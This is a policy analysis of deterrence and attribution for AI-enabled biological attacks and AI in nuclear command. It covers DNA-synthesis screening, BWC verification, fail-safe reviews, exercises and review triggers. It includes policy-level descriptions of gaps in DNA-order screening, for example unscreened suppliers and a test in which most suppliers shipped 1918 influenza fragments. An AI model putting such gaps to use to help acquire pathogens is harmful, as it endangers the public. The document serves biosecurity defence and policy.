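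The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters tried to mislead investigators with a simple forgery, dating the notes 11 September and praising Allah in them. In late October ABC News reported that tests had found bentonite, a clay additive that it linked to Iraq's weapons programme. The White House denied the report and investigators never confirmed it. By the time of the report, genetic tests had identified the anthrax as the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in research.

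Finding the laboratory took several years. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain, and scientists tested them for four genetic variants found in the letters. Only eight samples had all four. The FBI traced those eight to a single flask at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, but more than 100 people could have had access to it. If each were equally likely to be the attacker, even an almost perfect genetic match would leave only about a 1% chance that any one of them was guilty.

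Agents spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had once worked at the same laboratory. He had nothing to do with the letters, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement with him worth $5.8 million. By then the FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist who looked after the flask. Its case relied on his late hours in the laboratory, his emails and a sample that agents believed he had falsified. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI closed the case in February 2010. A year later a National Academies panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

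Modern sequencing would shorten the genetic work of the 2001 anthrax investigation from years to weeks, and AI could search the records of more than 10,000 interviews for contradictions, but neither would replace the detective work that connected a flask to a person. The sample collection also depended on the honesty of the laboratories that supplied it, including the suspect's own. If President George W. Bush had retaliated against Iraq for the letters in November 2001, he would have punished the wrong country for a crime that the FBI later traced to an American laboratory.

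### Weighing evidence that someone could have forged

Investigators can combine a suspicion with new evidence by using odds, the chance that a suspect is guilty divided by the chance that it is not:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × R

R = P(evidence | guilty) / P(evidence | not guilty)

Suppose analysts put the chance that a state carried out an attack at 60%, or odds of 1.5, and then find a laboratory notebook describing the same virus. They would expect to find such a notebook in 50% of cases if the state were guilty and in 10% if it were not, so the likelihood ratio, R, is 5. Multiplying the odds by R raises them to 7.5, which is a probability of 88%.

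Now suppose that somebody else might have used AI to forge the notebook. This raises the chance of finding it from 10% to 25% if the state is innocent. R falls to 2, so the odds rise only to 3, a probability of 75%. The possibility of forgery makes the notebook weaker evidence, even though nobody has shown that it is forged.

Additional pieces of evidence help only if they are independent. Three independent pieces, each with an R of 2, would raise the suspicion from 60% to 92%. But if one forger could have produced the notebook, the emails and the recorded phone call together, analysts should treat them as a single piece, and the probability rises only to 75%. The same problem arises when data from two warning sensors passes through one AI system.

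The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. An official who already gave Iraq a 60% chance of having sent the anthrax letters, and who believed the false bentonite report, could have raised that estimate to 88%. To limit this effect, two teams could separately write down their initial estimates before they see the evidence, then explain any differences between them.

How certain a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If B is the benefit of acting against a guilty state and W is the harm of acting against an innocent one, acting makes sense when the probability of guilt exceeds

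W / (W + B)

The ratios below are illustrative, and a cabinet could argue about each of them.

| Response | W compared with B | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions, closer surveillance | One quarter | 20% |
| Public accusation, sanctions that governments can lift | 4 times | 80% |
| Conventional strike on a laboratory | 19 times | 95% |
| Nuclear strike | 999 times | 99.9% |

On these figures, the possibility of forgery changes the decision. At 88% the government could impose sanctions, while at 75% it should keep investigating. Treatment, masks and vaccines don't require attribution, so the government should never delay them to establish it.

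A 99.9% standard may be impossible to meet. Starting from 60%, investigators would need five independent pieces of evidence with an R of 5, or ten with an R of 2. They also lack a long record of solved biological attacks to show that they are right 999 times in 1,000 when they claim 99.9% confidence. The evidence might come close to the standard if the attacker openly declared the attack or troops witnessed it during a war. After a covert attack, though, a careful president probably could not carry out a nuclear threat.

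An outbreak does not destroy missiles in their silos, so a president who waits a month for better evidence of who caused it can still respond. The rule that an officer must check AI output against separate sources before it reaches the president should apply to attribution too, where the officer would have days to do it. Any UN member can also ask the secretary-general to send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, without a vote in the Security Council. Their findings would carry more weight abroad than those of an American AI system that nobody else could examine.

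### Three strategies for the same attack

Three American proposals published in 2026 offer different ways to prevent or answer a biological attack. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the National Defense University launched the *Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* on 12 March. It is meant to convince enemies that an attack would fail and that the United States would find them. Kadlec said at the launch that those who use biological weapons "will regret their choice". *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework* (Tune, 2026) lists the framework's three parts as preparation, reducing access to pathogens and expertise, and attribution with AI.

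*Deterrence by Resilience*, from Harvard, relies more on civilian institutions. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that threats of denial and punishment are increasingly insufficient. Their proposal, which is still largely deterrence by denial, is to make an attack less rewarding through national disease monitoring, faster clinical trials and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, as it can with airlines' aircraft.

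RAND's August report has a narrower purpose. According to ScholarPeer, it covers only events at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19 and focuses on preventing a release. Its nine measures limit access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

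Suppose an apocalyptic group of five people in a friendly country uses a downloaded AI model to plan an engineered virus. The group buys DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders, releases the virus in an American airport and leaves forged documents that implicate North Korea.

RAND's approach offers the most chances to stop this group before the release. If each of four barriers independently stopped half of all attempts, only about 6% would get through. But the downloaded model removes one barrier and the careless supplier removes another, so 25% would get through. RAND also proposes that AI companies, DNA suppliers and agencies pool their warning signs. If an AI company and a supplier had a million customers in common and each flagged one in 1,000, each would have 1,000 people to investigate. Only about one innocent customer would appear on both lists if the flags were independent.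 In practice the overlap would be larger, because a virologist might trigger both flags. The companies would also be sharing information about many people who had done nothing wrong.

Once the virus is in the airport, the Harvard plan offers the most help. Monitoring might detect the virus sooner, and the reserve could begin making drugs. The group would not care that the country was likely to recover, so resilience would limit the damage but would not deter the attack.

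The Pentagon framework would be most useful for rejecting the false trail to North Korea, if its attribution tools could resist forgery. Its promise to strip attackers of their anonymity goes well beyond what such tools have been shown to do. The framework would also need experienced people, but according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the administration has taken steps to shrink or abolish several offices that deal with unconventional weapons, including the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction.

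The comparison would change if North Korea had really ordered the attack. A state can make its own DNA and train its own scientists, so controls on suppliers and commercial models would barely slow it. But it has leaders and territory to lose, and it would gain little from an attack that the United States could detect, trace and contain.

| Attacker | Can threats or resilience deter it? | Can controls block it? | Most useful strategy |
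|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Unreliably | Often, by limiting information and materials | RAND |
| Apocalyptic group | Hardly at all | Sometimes, if it still needs outside suppliers | RAND before release, Harvard afterwards |
| Political terrorist group | Partly, if a failed attack would embarrass it | Sometimes | RAND and Harvard |
| State programme | Yes, if attribution is credible | Rarely | Pentagon framework and Harvard |
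| Careless laboratory | No, because it intends no attack | Yes, through safety rules | Harvard |

Attribution may attract some terrorists, since many want the credit. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) accepts that denial is important but argues that it is not enough alone, because a weapons programme can be hidden inside legitimate science and its effects may be delayed or ambiguous.

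The last row of the table deserves more attention than deterrence strategies normally give it. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises at RAND in which 119 officials and specialists faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while several states and groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants' advice depended partly on where they set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. Their top priority was better surveillance and early warning, which would help whatever the cause of an outbreak.

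The three strategies are compatible, but they compete for money and attention. Several of RAND's measures would be less effective if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Downloadable AI models may improve greatly in that time, so officials should start with controls on physical materials.

### Checking who buys synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening is the most practical of these controls because most people who want a long piece of DNA still order it from a company. If the order or the customer looks suspicious, a specialist can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

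A test in 2023 showed how unreliable these checks could be. With the FBI's approval, and without using AI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The later Microsoft study of redesigned proteins revealed a newer weakness in checks that already failed to catch simpler tricks.

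The White House's November 2026 policy on buying DNA is attached to federal grants, so it does not cover an attacker who pays with private money. The Belfer Center had warned before the policy appeared that American rules did not bind every private supplier, and the policy leaves that gap open. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary.

Screening protects less than it seems to when some suppliers don't do it. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have an 86% chance of being caught, but one who knew which supplier doesn't screen could avoid screening entirely. A law that extended screening to the last tenth of the market would therefore protect more than a small improvement in the other suppliers' screening software.

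Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend making customer and sequence checks mandatory. Suppliers would judge a sequence by what it is likely to do, as well as by its resemblance to a known pathogen. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* supports this change because fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. But function is difficult to predict, and a cautious program would stop many harmless orders. Suppliers would also need to share records to recognise an order split among several companies.

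Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, could let buyers bypass the suppliers. The Harvard plan would require manufacturers to check who buys the machines and to build in software that blocks dangerous sequences. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) suggests inspecting the digital records of a design before anyone makes the DNA. A design with no records, or with records of repeated attempts to avoid detection, would deserve a closer look. Attackers could forge the records, so inspecting them should supplement the check on the sequence.

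Livermore participants warned that a screening requirement which a large company would hardly notice could threaten a start-up's survival. A government could provide the screening software free, pay for specialists to review difficult orders and protect compliant companies from lawsuits. It could then secretly place test orders every few months and publish how many each supplier caught.

Controls on biological data could also slow attackers. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND report, told Owens that scientists should keep producing large public datasets but that only legitimate researchers should have access to the most dangerous ones. Useful experimental data will probably stay scarce even as AI models spread, so restricting the data could work for longer than restricting the models. But nobody can recall data once they are published, and a narrow definition of a legitimate researcher could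 shut out scientists in poorer countries who study the same diseases.

### Using AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that "everyone can trust". The United States had opposed formal verification since 2001. According to Buchanan and colleagues, many of the Livermore participants welcomed the change, but others pointed out that the government had published no plan and that the states under most suspicion could block one.

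An AI system could compare countries' annual declarations with scientific papers, trade records, job advertisements and satellite images. It might notice that a laboratory had bought far more equipment than its declared work needed, or that a group of scientists had stopped publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov used this kind of evidence in 1942, when he noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and correctly suspected that the United States was working on a bomb.

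AI could make that kind of search routine, but most of what it found would be innocent. Suppose that 20 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories were working on weapons, and that software flagged 90% of those and 2% of the lawful ones. It would flag 18 weapons laboratories and about 200 lawful ones, so only 8% of the flagged laboratories would be working on weapons. A flag would be useless as proof of guilt, but inspectors would have 218 places to ask about instead of 10,000.

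The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and software that analyses purchase orders cannot determine what the people running a laboratory intend. Developers also have very few confirmed weapons programmes to train it on, and a government that knew which patterns the system flagged could supply false records to avoid them. Russia and China would have little reason to trust a model trained in the United States, and the United States would distrust one trained in China.

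Governments could begin with a voluntary trial in which several states agree on the data and publish the software. They could test the software by hiding invented weapons programmes among real laboratory records, then measuring how many it found and how often it flagged an innocent laboratory. Members would treat a flag as grounds for a question or an invitation to visit. In a volume from NTI, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane recommend a similar combination of greater transparency, stronger attribution and clear accountability to discourage states from seeking biological weapons. If a state refused to answer any questions, other governments would have a reason to watch it more closely and to have their own evidence ready before an outbreak, although the refusal would not prove guilt.

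## Testing the revised doctrine and keeping it current

A government needs to test a revised doctrine before a nuclear attack or an epidemic happens. It can ask outsiders to look for ways the system might fail, and it can have the officials who would make the decisions rehearse them. The results go out of date as AI changes, so the doctrine also needs a rule for when to repeat the tests.

### Fail-safe reviews

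One of the first known uses of "fail-safe" for nuclear forces was in a 1958 US Air Force memorandum, according to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025). The Air Force wanted to launch its bombers on a warning without starting a war by mistake. Crews would fly towards their targets but turn back unless they received an order to continue, so they would also turn back if their radio failed. The term now covers any safeguard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples including coded locks, switches that physically prevent detonation, and the rule that no single person can launch a weapon.

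A fail-safe review checks whether those safeguards still work. Senator Sam Nunn pressed for the first American review, which ran from 1990 to 1992. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead it. Her commission called for more than 50 steps (Andreasen, 2024, *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*). The best-known result is that the Navy added coded locks to its submarine missiles in the late 1990s.

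Congress ordered the second review 30 years after the first finished, citing new threats in "the cyber, space, and information warfare domains". That was a long time for the safeguards to go without a full outside check. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that nobody had carried out a full cyber inspection of American nuclear weapons other than the land-based missiles.

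The public knows almost nothing about what the second review found, and accounts differ on whether Congress has been briefed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, while Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet received one. The briefing may have come after he wrote, or reached only a few members. The Pentagon could clear this up by publishing the date of the briefing and the number of recommendations it has adopted, neither of which would help an enemy.

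Other nuclear-armed states publish less about such checks, and France publishes the most among these states. Its defence code separates the people who keep the weapons secure from those who carry out orders to use them, and the government updated its rules in 2024 to cover new threats to information systems. Britain has a group that audits its deterrent for weaknesses, but the group's work is secret.

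A state can conduct a fail-safe review without a treaty or foreign inspectors, which is a great advantage while the nuclear powers agree on so little. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists a 2026 statement of support that the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, joined. However, Berghofer notes that "fail-safe" is hard to translate into Chinese or Russian.

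### Adding AI to the review

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

When a trained model misreads a cloud, engineers cannot trace the error through design drawings as they could a fault in a coded lock. The supplier can also change the model after it has passed its tests.

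The Nuclear Threat Initiative has campaigned for fail-safe reviews since 2020. No government has published a case of AI causing an accident in a nuclear force, so the group's argument depends on how the technology works rather than on a record of failures. The argument is most convincing about testing, because a review every 30 years cannot keep up with software that changes several times a year.

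The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people and machines together for false alarms, drift (a model's loss of accuracy as the world becomes less like its training data) and resistance to manipulation. It also recommends "firebreaks" to stop a tool approved for maintenance from being used in warning or planning without new tests and new permission. These would guard against a tool's role changing gradually without anyone deciding to allow it.

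The people who maintain the AI also need vetting, because a contractor who can retrain a warning model might do as much damage as an officer with a launch key. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggests extending the American vetting programme for nuclear staff as AI spreads into command systems.

### An exercise that joins both doctrines

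A fail-safe review examines equipment and procedures, but it cannot show what tired officials would do if a disease outbreak and a nuclear crisis happened at the same time. That combination is plausible. In 2020, COVID-19 infected more than a quarter of the crew of the USS Theodore Roosevelt, an American aircraft carrier, and kept it in port for weeks. An outbreak at a submarine base could weaken the second-strike force without an attack.

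In the illustrative exercise below, the disease is natural and the rival is holding a routine missile drill. The controllers write down these facts before the exercise starts. The players are officials acting in their own roles, including people from the health department, STRATCOM and the White House.

| Time | What the controllers tell the players | What the players must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Forty sailors at a missile-submarine base have an unknown fever, and a rival has begun a large missile exercise | Whether to send submarines to sea with crews who may be infected |
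| Day 2 | One AI system puts the chance that the virus is engineered at 80%, and another puts it at 15% | What to tell the president, and whether to raise the alert level |
| Day 3, morning | A recording appears in which a rival general seems to order the virus's release | Whether to accuse the rival or use the hotline |
| Day 3, afternoon | A satellite reports a missile launch, and an AI display that also counts the outbreak as evidence rates an attack as likely | How to brief the president within a few minutes |
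| Day 4 | The controllers switch off every AI tool | How to keep treating patients and watching for missiles |

Several teams should play the same scenario, some with the AI tools and some without. The controllers should also run a version in which the rival did release the virus and the more alarming system is right. Otherwise players would learn that it is always safe to ignore the AI, which would be a dangerous assumption in their real work.

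Data from the exercise must never appear on a live warning display, as training data did in 1979. The government should also tell rivals that the exercise is taking place, since Soviet leaders may have misread a NATO exercise in 1983.

The fiscal 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to hold tabletop exercises on commanding cyberspace operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Planners could use the staff and methods from those exercises to test the revised doctrine, but would have to bring in the health agencies.

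### What observers should record

Observers should note each team's own judgement before it sees any AI output. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, writes about civil nuclear regulation and warns that reviewers gradually think differently when the machine's answer routinely comes first. A simple measure of its influence is

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

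Suppose a team first puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%, sees the AI's figure of 80%, and settles on 65%. Then w, the fraction of the way the team moved toward the AI's figure, is 0.75. That would be reasonable if the AI was right. If w is also 0.75 in the version where the AI is wrong, the team cannot tell good advice from bad.

Writing down a first estimate may make people more careful than they would be in a real crisis. A few teams should therefore skip that step, so that observers can compare their final decisions with those of the other teams.

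Stein also describes errors of omission, in which a reviewer does nothing because the software raised no alarm. Observers should list the clues the AI failed to flag and count how many the players found anyway. They should also record how long each check took, who looked at the original data, and whether a disagreement among analysts reached the person playing the president. On the fourth day, the most useful thing to record may be who no longer knew how to do the work by hand.

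Few teams will take part in the exercises, so an exercise is much better at finding a fault than at proving that none exists. If 20 teams play and none presents an unchecked AI output to the president as evidence, reviewers can conclude only that such failures probably happen less than 15% of the time, using the rule of thumb for rare events.

Each fault an exercise finds also needs an owner and a deadline before the exercise ends, or it may go unfixed. From January to August 2019, the health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a respiratory virus that spread from China to the United States. Kadlec, now at the Pentagon, oversaw it. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and a shortage of money and supplies. COVID-19 reached the country about three months later, and the same problems appeared again.

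### People, access and secrets

The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting described much the same gap. A government could hire people who know both subjects, but there are probably too few of them. It would be quicker to post missile-warning officers and biologists to AI testing teams for a year, and to post AI evaluators to command centres and public-health laboratories.

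Testers also need access to models before release and to the results of tests the models failed. Much of this access now depends on goodwill. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting on biological defence in July 2025, and later briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Either side can end this kind of cooperation. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out publicly over contract terms. A written agreement should keep safety testing going during disputes over other matters.

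STRATCOM cannot send recordings from its warning sensors to a company's office, and a company will not willingly hand over the weights of its best model. The tests could be run in a sealed government computing centre, where security-cleared company engineers install a copy of the model and officers supply the data. For biological tests, Congress needs the score and what it means for policy, but the details of how a model helped with a dangerous task should stay with a small team.

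Each doctrine also needs one official who keeps the list of assumptions, tests and deadlines and has to explain any missed deadline, though others would share the work. For nuclear forces, this could be the deputy secretary of defense. For biological defence, it could be the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whom the Senate confirms and Congress can question in public.

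### A policy without the staff to carry it out

The revision of the American rules on buying synthetic DNA shows that an order with a deadline can still run late when too few people are available to carry it out. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the 2024 rules within 90 days. The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late (Severance and Jordan, 2026, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). It takes full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after the order.

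By then the White House had lost most of its biosecurity team. Former officials told The Washington Post that the replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor. The White House also emptied its pandemic office, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. The Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, found that federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly the next year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts.

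A White House official replied that its commitment was "clear and ongoing" and that the administration had been developing policy for over a year. The official called the Biden-era rules inadequate and technically limited, despite the number of people who had worked on them. The official did not answer questions about staffing.

The finished policy gives that reply some support. Suppliers vouched for themselves under the old rules, but the standards institute NIST will now test them, and a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. A large staff evidently does not guarantee a strong policy. The former officials were anonymous, and their account does not prove that the cuts caused the delay. But during those 15 months Microsoft published its warning about AI-designed proteins, and suppliers were still working under rules the government had said it would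 replace.

NIST may now face the shortage, as it has to write standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both software and suppliers. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". In a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

Progress would be easier to judge against numerical targets. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers are weak. A government that publishes test results should therefore first give each supplier time to fix any failure.

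### The Pentagon's AI steering committee

In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs chair it, and they are senior enough to get a doctrine changed. The committee must forecast how advanced AI will develop, study its effects on American doctrine and training, and assess how adversaries might use it. None of the tasks that Basumallik and colleagues list is specifically about nuclear or biological weapons, but all could include them.

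The committee has few resources for its mandate. It has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months, so it may hold just three or four meetings before its report is due in January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy principals may delegate the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the hard disagreements. As of 30 June 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had met the April deadline for setting up the committee, although the law did not require an announcement.

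The committee is also due to close on 31 December 2027, one day before the act's deadline for the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems. Unless the assessments finish early, the people responsible for long-term AI policy will disband without seeing the results.

Congress could extend the committee by a year and ask it to cover the nuclear assumptions explicitly. It also has a model for ensuring follow-up. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must give annual briefings on how it is carrying out the advice of a commission on strategic posture, and negotiators on the 2026 act proposed withholding some of the department's money until the first briefing. The same condition would give the committee's chairs a reason to attend.

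### The July 2026 policy on risky biology

The White House's policy on high-risk life-science research ends federal funding for work that makes biological agents more dangerous, and for certain research abroad. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the policy does not generally ban purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents. It does apply when researchers plan to make a dangerous agent they designed on a computer. OSTP will convene a group from several agencies to monitor AI and biology.

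Drawing the line at physical work leaves scientists free to design vaccines and protects one of the barriers that AI has lowered least. But a federally funded team could lawfully design a dangerous virus and publish the sequence, and someone with private money could then try to make it. The policy would be stronger if it required review before researchers published designs above a stated level of danger. Some scientists already find the policy too vague and fear it will obstruct legitimate research, so the danger level would need a precise definition.

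The monitoring group could also maintain and check the biological triggers, but it would need the authority to act on them. If a new model crosses a threshold, the group should be able to send the policy back to OSTP with a deadline.

### Review dates and triggers

Scheduling reviews for fixed dates lets agencies plan their staff and money, and rivals are less likely to read a routine review as a sign of alarm. A scheduled review can also catch a change that nobody thought to watch for. The new DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is reasonable for its legal duties but not nearly often enough for the screening software.

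The United States has already used triggers, which start work when a specified event occurs. The fiscal 2022 defence act links a Nuclear Posture Review to any unilateral presidential plan to change the nuclear stockpile or deployed weapons by more than 20%, according to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days whenever it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and to give its reasons.

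Events can also force a review that no law requires. In 2014, allegations of cheating in nuclear exams led Chuck Hagel, then defense secretary, to order two reviews of the nuclear forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the independent team had three months to finish. The reviews found that crews at three missile bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads, which they sent to each other by courier. An event can therefore be a good reason for a review even when the problems found have little to do with it.

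The best arrangement is a short check every year, a full review every four years and a few triggers for extra reviews in between. The five triggers below are proposals, and officials would need to adjust the thresholds after trying them.

| Trigger | Who reports it | What follows | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a laboratory trial with harmless materials, a model at least doubles the share of novices who finish | Government AI evaluators | The White House reviews its prevention plans within 90 days | Luck in a small trial |
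| A downloadable model matches the biological test score of a closed model that its developer offers only to vetted users | Government AI evaluators | Officials stop counting on company safeguards to block that kind of help | The model saw the test questions in training |
| An AI tool enters the warning chain, or a supplier changes one already there | STRATCOM | Crews repeat the tests before relying on it | A trivial software update |
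| Navy hunters using AI follow an American submarine for 24 hours in more than one trial in 20 | Navy | The secretary of defense reviews the second-strike assumption within 30 days | The hunters had unrealistic hints |
| More than 10% of disguised test orders for dangerous DNA get past certified suppliers | NIST | Suppliers install improved software within 60 days | The test sequences would not have worked |

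Chance alone could set off some of these triggers. In the 2025 laboratory trial, four novices finished with AI and five without it. If nine had finished with AI and four without, the result would have set off the first trigger, though a gap that small could easily be luck. A result should set off the trigger only if the trial was large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

Testing many models makes false triggers more common. If a written test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model, and evaluators test 12 models a year, the chance of at least one false trigger is 46%. A second, independent test with the same error rate would cut that chance to about 3%. A trigger should therefore start a quick check, and only a confirmed result should change the doctrine. The delay is acceptable for most triggers, but a new warning tool should stay out of service until its check is complete.

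An office that wanted to skip the tests could also avoid a trigger deliberately by calling an AI tool a routine upgrade, so the rule should cover any software that changes what a warning crew sees. The submarine trigger has to stay secret, because announcing that it had fired would tell rivals that American submarines had become easier to find. A few members of Congress should still know when it has fired, so that the Navy is not alone in judging a problem with its own submarines.

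### Signs of a review in name only

A weak review can still produce a long and confident document. The clearest warning sign is that the document mentions AI often but changes none of the doctrine's assumptions. Three other signs are that no named official is responsible for the findings, nobody has set aside money, and no test could show the new doctrine to be wrong. The table applies these signs to the official efforts described above.

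| Effort | Has an assumption changed? | Owner | Money | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review, finished 2024 | Not public | Secretary of defense | Not public | Not public |
| AI steering committee | Not yet | Two senior chairs | None of its own | None required |
| Life-science policy, July 2026 | Partly, since it recognises risks from AI but exempts most computational work | OSTP | Unclear | Monitoring, with no public threshold |
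| DNA policy, November 2026 | Yes, it no longer trusts suppliers to vouch for themselves | NIST, for standards and testing | Uncertain | NIST will test software and suppliers |

The DNA policy does best, although it was late and covers only federally funded buyers. The fail-safe review may have done excellent work, but outsiders cannot tell. The signs are just as important when secrecy makes them harder to see, and cleared members of Congress can ask the same four questions in private.

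A review can succeed without changing the doctrine. If the Navy's best submarine hunters, using the best software available, could not find its submarines, reviewers would be right to keep the assumption that the submarines can stay hidden. The review should then record who ran the trial, what software they used and when they will repeat it.
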